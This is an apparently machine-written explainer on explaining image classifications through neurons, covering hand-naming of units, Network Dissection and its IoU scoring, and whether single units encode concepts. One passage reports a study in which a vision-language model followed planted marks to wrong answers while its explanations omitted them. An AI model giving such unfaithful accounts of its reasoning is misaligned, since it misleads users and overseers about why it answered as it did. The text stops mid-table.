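# Explaining image classifications in words by matching neurons to concepts

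## What it means to explain a classification through its neurons

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class from a fixed list, such as bicycle, horse or wall clock. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples. This training produces millions of numbers whose meaning is not obvious, even to the engineers who ran it.

A neuron-based explanation is an attempt to say in ordinary words why a network assigned a particular class to a particular image. It relies on researchers' observation in the 2010s that some individual neurons in these networks respond to things people have words for, such as wheels, dogs' faces or grass. If a network has a neuron for wheels, and that neuron contributed to the network's choice of the bicycle class, then "this is a bicycle because it has two wheels" could describe what happened inside the network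 as well as being a sensible remark about bicycles.

### From pixels to class scores

The classic design is the convolutional network, which takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a grid called the activation map, with one number per position, high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before it. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the early work, has five such layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters.

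One filter, applied at every position, counts as one unit. The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. For example, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, use it for both units and filters.

Units in early layers respond to edges and colours. Deeper units draw on a larger region of the image, though a smaller one than their connections cover. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this region in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* by covering small patches of an image one at a time and recording how much a unit's activation changed. For units in the last convolutional stage of a scene classifier, the connections cover a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that mattered averaged about 72 pixels wide. A high value in a deep activation map therefore points to a fairly definite spot in the image, which one can inspect.

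The network still has to get from maps to classes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe the simplest arrangement. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer. Pooling collapses each map to one number:

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

(The operation goes by the name of global average pooling. A sum and an average differ only by a fixed factor, which the weights can absorb.) The score for class $c$ is then a weighted sum of these numbers,

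$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where $w_k^c$ is a weight that the network learned for that unit and that class. A last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities: $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})$.

So the bicycle score, or logit, is a sum with one term per unit. A wheel unit with a large positive bicycle weight raises the score, and a fur unit with a negative weight lowers it. AlexNet's score does not split this way because the network has three further layers between the maps and the classes. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers to get the simple sum, but AlexNet's error rate on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 42.6% to 44.9%, even after they added two convolutional layers to compensate.

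Many newer classifiers are transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a network can classify images without convolution by cutting each image into patches and processing them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. Each channel in a transformer layer still produces one value per patch, so a unit still has an activation map. However, each value corresponds less closely to one location in the image, because it can also depend on all the other patches.

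### What the bicycle sentence needs

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a bicycle, and someone says, "This is a bicycle because it has two wheels." For this explanation to be true of the network, some unit must respond to wheels in general, over many images. That unit must also have been active on this photograph, and its activity must have raised the bicycle score.

None of these follows from the others. A genuine wheel unit can be active on the photograph but carry a bicycle weight near zero, so that detecting the wheels barely affects the bicycle score. Or a unit can raise the bicycle score strongly but actually respond to the bike rack, which makes the label "wheels" wrong even though the unit's contribution was calculated correctly. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) organises its explanations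 around nearly the same questions: why (which units drove the prediction), what (the pattern each one detects) and where (the part of the image where it was active).

A caption can be produced without examining the classifier's neurons. A captioning model shown the same photograph might write "a bicycle with two wheels against a wall", and it would write the same even if the classifier had labelled the picture a toaster.

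In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) use birds to distinguish explanations from descriptions and definitions. A caption that mentions a big bird on the water with a white neck and black back is a fair description of a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. A definition of the species may list features that the photograph does not show. An explanation, on their account, should mention features that are visible in the image and help distinguish the class, such as the grebe's red eye.

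Hendricks and colleagues also drew a distinction that matters more here, between introspective explanations and justifications. An introspective explanation reports how the model reached its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification says how the visible evidence fits the output, as in "because it has red eyes". They reasonably chose to build justifications, because people who know nothing about filters can use them. Their sentence generator received the image features and the predicted species, and training rewarded it for sentences from which a second network could recover the species. This makes the sentences specific, but it does not tie the red eyes to anything that affected the classifier's score. The people who wrote the training sentences were also describing birds, not giving reasons for a classification. *Attentive Explanations*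 (2016) likewise counts a system as a justification system if it picks out distinguishing attributes without access to a specific model.

You can't tell which kind a sentence is just by reading it. *InterpNET* (2017) compared four versions of a system for explaining bird classifications with a captioning baseline. For a tree sparrow, two of the versions and the captioner produced the same words, about a brown crown, brown primaries and a brown belly. The bicycle sentence is meant to be both kinds at once, since it reports that "filter 2 has a high activation" in words a person would use about a bicycle.

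### Faithful and plausible

Two standard terms for judging explanations come from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one property without the other.

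In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) describe explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They showed scenes with coloured polygons to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text, which can answer questions about a picture), and asked for a polygon's colour. They then took 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly and added marks indicating that a wrong option was correct. The model chose the wrong colour in 44 of the 50, and in 40 of those its explanation never mentioned the marks. In one scene it reported a purple polygon as red. Someone reading that explanation would conclude that the model had misjudged the colour, and would not look for the marks.

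A true explanation can also sound absurd. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses very well, and traced its horse decisions largely to a source tag in the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. "This is a horse because there is small print in the corner" is an unconvincing explanation, but it was accurate, because the classifier's answer changed from car to horse when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. That classifier was of an older type, not a neural network, but the same team found a neural network that identified aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders.

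Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and images.

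Faithfulness is hard to measure. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) had five vision-language models answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. They then edited each picture to change a feature the explanation had cited, and asked again. A language model judged the results, giving a point only if both the new answer and the new explanation fitted the edit. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score fell to 0.56 when a different language model prepared the edits and judged the results, so the score depends considerably on which model does this. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

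These results concern models that comment on their own answers. An explanation built from the classifier's neurons does not rely on such comments, but it requires the neurons to have names.

### Naming units by hand

The first names for neurons came from people. In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, Zhou and colleagues used two networks of the same design, one trained on 1.3 million images of objects and the other on 2.4 million images of places such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they collected the 60 images that activated it most, blanked out everything except the active region, and showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers typed a word or phrase for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. A unit's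 precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

The researchers were surprised that the scene network learned to detect objects without being taught about them. In its last convolutional stage, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different sort. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes scenes (0.84) than with how often it appears (0.54). Of the 256 units in that stage, 115 detected no object.

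A year later, the same group combined the names of units with their weights. Zhou and colleagues ranked the units in the pooling network described above by their weight for each class. Units for dog faces and body fur ranked highest for the Lakeland terrier, and units for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked highest for the living room. They compared the network to a bag of words in which each unit is a word, and much of the later work literally treats units as words.

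Naming a unit from the images that activate it most overstates how well the name fits, because nobody checks what else activates the unit. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran a stricter test. They treated each filter of an AlexNet as a detector for each of 105 object parts and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses the part or fires elsewhere. The best single filter for bicycle wheels scored 60.0 in the fourth layer and 57.1 in the fifth. The best filter in any layer scored only 4.1 for handlebars and 2.1 for saddles. So this network had a wheel unit but nothing one could fairly call a handlebar unit. Some of its wheel filters worked on cars as well as bicycles.

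Even the wheel figure came from favorable test conditions. The researchers showed the network only the region containing the object, fitted a correction that turned each filter's response into a box of the right size and shape, and tested on images the network had seen in training. With these advantages and the best combination of filters for each part, 34 of the 105 parts passed a threshold of 30.

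They also asked people what the filters matched, and the count was much lower than in the 2014 study. For a given object class, an average of 7% of the filters matched a part, and another 13% matched a background, colour, texture or similar. Part of the gap must come from the method. The earlier workers saw the images that most activated each unit, whatever their class, whereas these annotators saw each filter's top ten images within one class, so a filter that responds clearly to wheels could show no pattern in images of cats. More encouragingly, when the researchers switched off one filter at a time, only about nine of 256 mattered much to a given class, and 40% of those matched a part. When they blacked out parts of the image instead, the wheel was the only part of a bicycle that strongly affected the class score.

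*B-cos Networks* (2022) describes another wheel unit, neuron 739 in a layer of a later and much deeper network, that is robust to changes in the wheel's colour, size and pose. Software now does most of the naming. It can compare the region where a unit is active with regions that people have already outlined and labelled. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used this method to label unit 150 of a scene classifier as an airplane detector.

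### From names to a sentence

The bicycle sentence has a form that Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) described in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. They observed that people like explanations of the shape "A is something because of B, C, and D", for example that something is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Such an explanation is short, and its reasons are high-level concepts. A network's output combines thousands of units across dozens of layers, so it is neither short nor expressed in high-level concepts. Qi and colleagues doubted that naming filters one by one would ever give a concise account.

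To fix this, the researchers attached a small extra network that reduces a layer to a few new features, whose weighted sum can reproduce the original score. For a European goldfinch, the two features that contributed most to the score highlighted the golden feathers (63.1) and the red forehead (15.2). The researchers left it to people to name the features from the highlighted pictures and write the sentence.

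Later work has mostly gone back to the network's own units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, takes the ten most relevant neurons for a class such as ambulance and compares them with the concepts one would expect for that class.

Getting from such units to the bicycle sentence takes five steps. The first is to name the units, by hand or by software, so that one of them is labeled "wheel". The second is to check the name on images that weren't used to choose it, because if the unit also fires on plates and clocks, every sentence that uses the name will contain a false word. The third is to measure how much each unit contributed to the bicycle score on this photograph, and the fourth is to write the sentence from the names of the few that contributed most. The fifth is to test the sentence against the network, for instance by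 switching off the wheel unit or painting over the wheels and seeing whether the bicycle score falls.

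## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled image regions

In the 2014 study, people looked at 60 images to name a single unit. That is impractical for a network such as ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a program to name the units. They took photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects, ran them through a trained network, and compared the outlines with the regions where each unit was most active. If a unit's active regions match outlined wheels better than anything else, the program labels the unit "wheel".

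Segmentation, a standard task in computer vision, means marking the pixels that belong to a certain kind of thing. Network Dissection in effect scores how well each unit segments each concept on a long list, although nobody trained the units to do this. Scores range from 0 to 1, so researchers can use them to compare units or whole networks.

### The probe dataset

The photographs come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. According to the conference slides of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, Broden contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

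| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels |

(The six counts add up to 1,376, probably because some words count in two categories, for instance as an object and as a part. *Net2Vec* (2018), which reused Broden without its scenes and textures, had 682 concepts left. That is exactly 1,197 minus 468 and 47, so the overlap seems to be among the other four categories.)

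To merge the five vocabularies, the researchers combined synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 synonyms that were too general (such as "machine" for a car), and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, if Pascal-Part labels a pixel "left front cat leg" and the cat is black, Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black".

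The code that Bau and colleagues published labels colours automatically, giving each pixel the most probable of eleven colour names. It uses probabilities that another team had worked out from Google Images.

### From activation map to mask

The program shows the network every image in Broden, without changing any weights, and records each unit's activation maps. The values have no common scale, since an activation of 20 might be exceptional for one unit and ordinary for another. Each unit $k$ therefore gets its own threshold $T_k$, the level that its activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images:

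$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The threshold is strict. In VGG-16, one of the networks tested, the last activation maps measure 14 by 14, so a unit there produces about 12.4 million values over 63,305 images. About 62,000 of those values lie above the threshold. That is an average of roughly one position per image, although a unit that detects wheels would presumably have several in a picture of traffic and none in most pictures of bedrooms.

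The maps are also much coarser than the outlines. The program enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image, 227 by 227 pixels for AlexNet and 224 by 224 for the other networks. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gap between neighbouring values with a gradual transition, and it places each value at the centre of the image region that feeds that position. If $S_k(x)$ is the enlarged map for image $x$, the mask $M_k(x)$ consists of all the pixels where

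$$S_k(x) \ge T_k$$

The mask records where the unit was strongly active, but not how strongly. Because the threshold comes from the coarse map, the mask's coverage is approximately 0.5% of the pixels.

The details of the enlargement matter a little. *Net2Vec* applies the threshold before enlarging the maps. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version from the original team, enlarges the maps in a simpler way, which slightly changes the results. It can label a ResNet-18 in about 20 minutes.

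### Scoring a unit against a concept

Let $L_c(x)$ be the pixels of image $x$ that carry the label $c$. The score of unit $k$ for that concept is its intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The numerator is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The program sums each over all the images before dividing, which gives one score for the whole dataset. A picture with large wheels therefore counts for more than a picture with small ones. If the unit fires on a picture without wheels, its wheel score falls, a check that was missing when people named units from their top images.

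The sums leave out images that have no label in the same category as $c$. Texture labels, for example, exist in only one of the five collections. Without this rule, a unit that detects chequered patterns would score lower for responding to a chequered tablecloth in an image without texture labels.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. When a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the label with the highest score. They summarise a layer by counting the different concepts its units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors.

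Keeping only one label per unit loses information, because even the best single word from the list may describe the unit poorly. The researchers noticed that unit 225 in one layer of GoogLeNet, which they present as a dog detector, also fires on horses, and that unit 759, presented as an airplane detector, fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets.

The score also slightly overstates how well the best match fits, because Network Dissection uses the same images to choose the match and to score it. *Net2Vec* avoids this by choosing the best filter for a concept on one part of Broden and reporting its score on another.

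### A wheel unit, worked through

Take an invented unit and a small invented probe dataset. The unit's mask covers 4,000 pixels in total, outlined wheels cover 10,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 4,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 12,000 pixels, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{wheel}} = \frac{2{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx 0.167$$

Cars cover 60,000 pixels in the same images, and the mask shares 1,800 of them:

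$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{car}} = \frac{1{,}800}{4{,}000 + 60{,}000 - 1{,}800} = \frac{1{,}800}{62{,}200} \approx 0.029$$

The wheel score passes 0.04 and the car score does not. If no other concept scores higher, the unit's label is "wheel".

Half of the mask lies on wheels and 45% lies on cars (a car's wheel counts for both), so the two concepts would score almost equally if we considered only where the unit fires. Their IoU scores differ more because the union also includes the pixels that the mask misses, which number 58,200 for cars but only 8,000 for wheels. IoU therefore favours a concept whose total area is close to the mask's. This is often sensible, since a unit that marks only the wheels of cars is better described as a wheel unit.

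A score of 0.167 is normal for a real unit, even though the scale runs to 1. Zhou, Bau and colleagues' slides show eight labelled units from a DenseNet, one of them a wheel unit, with scores between 0.125 and 0.327. In ResNet-152, Bau and colleagues found a best score of 0.293 for trains and 0.142 for houses.

The label doesn't show what the other half of the mask covers. Those 2,000 pixels could be road next to the wheels, which would be harmless, or plates and clocks.

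### What the fixed mask size rules out

Every unit's mask covers about the same area, which limits how high the scores can be. Even if the invented unit's whole mask had been on cars, its car score would have been only 4,000/60,000, or 0.067.

The ceiling is easy to derive. Let $m$ be the share of pixels in the mask and $q$ the share that carry the concept. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

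$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, q)}{\max(m, q)}$$

With $m = 0.005$, a score of 0.04 is possible only if $q$ is between 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002 and 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. So a concept that covers less than about 0.02% of the pixels, or more than about 12.5%, cannot become a label, however well the unit tracks it. The lower limit is an average of ten pixels per image.

This assumes that the unit fires as often in the images used for scoring as it does in Broden as a whole. It may not, because the scoring leaves out images without labels in the right category. A unit that responds to textures could have a mask covering 2% of the texture photographs, which would make its maximum score for a widespread texture four times as high. For colours, the assumption is almost exact, because nearly every pixel in Broden has a colour name. The eleven colour names each cover about 9% of the pixels on average.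 A colour of that size can score at most 0.055, which barely passes the threshold, so some units that track a common colour must receive no colour label.

The lower limit arises because the mask always includes 0.5% of a unit's positions. If the unit responds strongly only to something very rare, most of the mask will cover weak responses to other things. A simulation in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which uses whole images instead of pixels, shows how low the score can get. The concept appears in 0.1% of the images, and the unit is active in 5% of them, including 90% of those that contain the concept. The IoU is only 0.018.

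Mask size also affects which kind of concept a unit is matched to. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. At the standard 0.5%, unit 46 of their AlexNet was labelled "painting" and unit 185 "horse". At a looser threshold, the best label for both was "brown". Across the whole layer, looser thresholds produced more labels for colours, textures and large regions, while a tighter one missed some objects.

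The ceiling on the score explains at least part of this. As an invented example, suppose that horses cover 1% of the pixels and brown things cover 10%. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, its highest possible score is 0.5 for "horse" and 0.05 for "brown". If the mask covers 4%, the highest possible score is 0.25 for "horse" and 0.4 for "brown".

The label "brown" is also correct, since unit 185 responds to brown things in general, though most strongly to horses. The researchers chose a tight threshold to get the more specific description. But a class score of the kind described earlier adds up a unit's activity at all positions, both weak and strong. A unit labelled "horse" can therefore add to the score because of a brown fence, and an explanation that used the label would mention a horse.

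### Is 0.04 too low?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that the best examples in the original paper reach only about 0.3, and that only a small fraction of units pass even in ResNet, the network that did best.

Bau and colleagues answered the first complaint by noting that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks much the same. That is a good defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use one unit's name in a sentence, because they need to know whether that particular name is right.

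Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted 774 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 trained on scenes. That is 38% of the layer's units, before adding detectors for parts, textures and other concepts, so the complaint that only a small fraction of units match concepts seems overstated. However, the 774 units detected only 84 different objects.

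A useful detector can also have a low IoU. The airplane unit in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* had an IoU of only 0.09 with outlined airplanes. Yet its peak activation alone separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures came from ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. IoU is lower when a unit marks the nose of an airplane but leaves out the wings. For an explanation such as "it has two wheels", whether the unit activates only when wheels are present matters more than how much of them it marks. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore a weak guarantee, but IoU is a rather harsh measure of what such an explanation needs.

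### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues had people rate the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. They began with the handwritten descriptions from the 2014 study and kept the units whose descriptions other raters had confirmed. For each of these units, raters on Mechanical Turk saw a word or short phrase and 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from the program, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues explain that the raters did not know which were which.

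| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Human phrases judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program did best in the last convolutional layer, conv5, where raters accepted 71% of its labels and 91% of the human phrases. Much of the gap comes from texture units, for which raters accepted only 39% of the program's labels, against 96% of the human ones. For both objects and parts, they accepted 75% of the program's labels, compared with 90% of the human ones for objects and 88% for parts. For the 21 scene units, they accepted slightly more of the program's labels than of the human ones, 86% against 81%.

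Some mismatches between the program's labels and people's labels are not clear errors. The program labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people put "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people put "windows". For a conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the program's label was "wheel" and the people's was "wheels".

The 71% figure is optimistic for a unit picked at random because it excludes the 62 conv5 units for which people had no confirmed description, although the program can produce a best match for those too. The ratings also have the same weakness as naming units by hand, because the raters saw only each unit's top images. Later researchers designed tests for this problem.

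### How labels change with depth and training

The labels support the idea that networks build objects from simpler patterns. Zhou, Bau and colleagues count 36 colour units and 19 texture units among the 57 describable units in conv1 of the scene-trained AlexNet. In conv5, only 12 of the 194 describable units are colour units, while 114 are object units, 21 are scene units and 16 are part units.

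Parts may be slightly easier to find just before the last convolutional layer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* examined a VGG-16 and found that units matched the most different objects in the last convolutional layer, at 51, but the most different parts two layers earlier, at 25 compared with 22 in the last. This small difference is a little inconvenient for explanations that mention parts such as wheels and handlebars, because units in the last convolutional layer have the simplest connection to the class score.

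What a network learned to classify affects what its units detect. Zhou, Bau and Torralba compared object detectors in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects, and on Places, a collection of scenes:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect objects | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
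| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes produced a wider range of object detectors in both designs. The researchers attribute this to scenes consisting of many objects, which makes detecting objects useful. In the networks trained on ImageNet, the most common detectors were for dogs.

In the extended paper, ResNet had the most unique detectors of all kinds, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking partly reflects layer size, since a layer with 2,048 units has more chances to match a concept than one with 256. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. Tripling AlexNet's conv5 layer to 768 units produced detectors for many more concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

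Networks that learned without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures, had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect when the input contains no colour. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Replacing the units with random mixtures of them also reduces the number, which bears on whether single units are the right things to label.

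A unit's label holds only for one set of weights, because what the unit detects can change as training continues. Some units detected roads before they came to detect cars or airplanes. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concepts. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Anyone who retrains a bicycle classifier would therefore have to label its units again.

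### Concepts that the probe dataset lacks

The program can only choose labels that are on its list. Zhou, Bau and colleagues list this first among the possible biases of their method, and it is the most serious one for explanations. If a unit responds to the corner of a room, Broden has no label for that. In the worked example, removing "wheel" from the list would leave the unit without a label, because "car" scores only 0.029. If "car" had scored 0.05, the program would have labelled it a car unit, and the output would not have shown that a better word was missing.

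They name four other biases. A unit may respond to something narrower than any concept on the list, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so score poorly on "chair". Several units may represent a concept jointly, which a unit-by-unit comparison cannot detect. The enlarged map can be off by a few pixels, because a unit is not always most sensitive to the centre of its region. Counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

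The choice of photographs can change a unit's label even when the right word is available. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, using two of the image collections inside Broden. Sixty of the units received very different labels. Unit 384 was labelled "washer" with the ADE images, at a score of 0.043, and "bicycle" with the Pascal images, at 0.201. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

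The mix of images is a more likely explanation for unit 384's result than a missing word, since both collections contain labelled bicycles. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE images. Unit 384 may respond to large circles, such as bicycle wheels and the round doors of washing machines, but the scores alone cannot show whether it does. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images.

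Replacing some images with others of the same kind does less harm. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of a probe dataset and used each one to label units of a ResNet-50. The labels from Network Dissection varied less than those from CLIP-Dissect, a later method that uses a vision-language model instead of outlines. They suspect that the outlines make the labels more stable. Stable labels can still be wrong if all the resamples share the same gaps.

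The original team later reduced its dependence on hand-labelled images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a segmentation network outlines the concepts, so any photographs can serve as probe images. The network recognises 1,825 concepts, and the mask covers the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. With the cut-off still at 0.04, a concept can now cover up to 25% of the pixels and still pass.

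The longer list is a smaller advance than its length suggests, because 1,340 of its entries are just the top, bottom, left and right halves of 335 object classes, each counted as a separate part. The outlines are also less reliable than hand-drawn ones. The segmentation network that produces them has an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit that detects wheels well can now get a low score because the reference outlines missed the wheels.

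Researchers still use the method and its 0.04 cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applied it to a ResNet-18, scoring learned combinations of units instead of single units. Together, the 407 combinations that passed matched 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects but only 11 parts.

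## Does one unit stand for one concept?

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label, which makes sense only if single units are the right things to label. A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position of the image, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and every other direction is a weighted mixture of units. A mixture also has an activation map, so one could label it the same way as a unit, by thresholding the map and comparing it with outlined wheels, for example.

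### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first was that most directions in activation space correspond to nameable concepts, so a random mixture of units would match a concept about as often as a single unit does. The second was that single units match concepts more often, because training tends to line concepts up with individual units. They assumed the first by default, since earlier researchers had found random mixtures of high-level units no harder to interpret than the units themselves.

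To test this, they rotated the axes. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 units, and drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns the whole space without stretching it. If $f$ is the list of activations at one position, the rotated list is $r = Qf$, so each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones:

$$r_j = \sum_{k=1}^{256} Q_{jk} f_k$$

The squares of the weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$. Each new unit therefore receives roughly a sixteenth of a wheel unit's activation, along with similar shares from 255 other units.

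The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then applying $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$ to the rotated vector $r$ gives every image the same classification as before.

In an invented example, a wheel unit has an activation of 3 and a bicycle weight of 2, and a fur unit has an activation of 1 and a bicycle weight of −1. The bicycle score is 6 − 1 = 5. Rotating both the activations and the weights by 45 degrees gives activations of $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$ and weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$. The score is now 2 + 3, which is still 5, but neither term is the contribution of wheels alone or fur alone.

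In the real network, the rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew. So the axes are special in this layer, and one likely reason is that the network sets negative totals to zero separately for each unit, which treats the axes differently from all other directions.

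This supports naming units, since the names reflect something the network learned. But a classifier's accuracy is not evidence that its units have good names, because the rotated network is exactly as accurate as the original.

The experiment does not establish that each unit stands for one concept. A unit that responds to both wheels and cats' faces counts as a match for whichever concept scores higher. Bau and colleagues also compared the units only with random mixtures of units, so a carefully chosen mixture could match wheels better than any single unit does.

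### Concepts spread over several units

*Net2Vec* looks for such mixtures by learning, for each concept, a weight for every filter in a layer. It multiplies each filter's thresholded activation map by its weight and adds up the results to get a single map for the concept, which can be scored against the outlines.

For most concepts, the learned mixture beat the best single filter. In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, Fong and Vedaldi report IoU improvements of up to 0.4. They also trained mixtures to tell whether an image contains a concept, and accuracy on this task kept rising until the mixture included about 40 or 50 filters.

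The number of filters needed varies a lot between concepts. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the scores for airplanes and sofas improved as the mixture included more filters. For birds and cows, the score peaked at a small number of filters and then dropped a little, probably because the extra weights fitted chance details of the training images. The mixture did worse than the single filter for a fair number of concepts. Most of these concepts either had very few example images or covered only about 1% of an image, and such a small area is hard to learn from a map of 13 by 13 values.

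The single filter that best matches a concept can be misleading. Unit 96 matched trains best, but the first train ranks only 27th among the images that activate it most. The images that best fitted the learned mixture of filters mostly showed trains or things resembling them, including buses and, less obviously, a washing machine.

Sharing also runs in the other direction, with one filter serving several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 filters in this layer that scored above 0.15 for more than one concept. These are five of them:

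| Filter | Concepts it matched, with IoU |
|---|---|
| 32 | swimming pool (0.31), aquarium (0.26), pool table (0.26) |
| 55 | tunnel (0.21), washer (0.18) |
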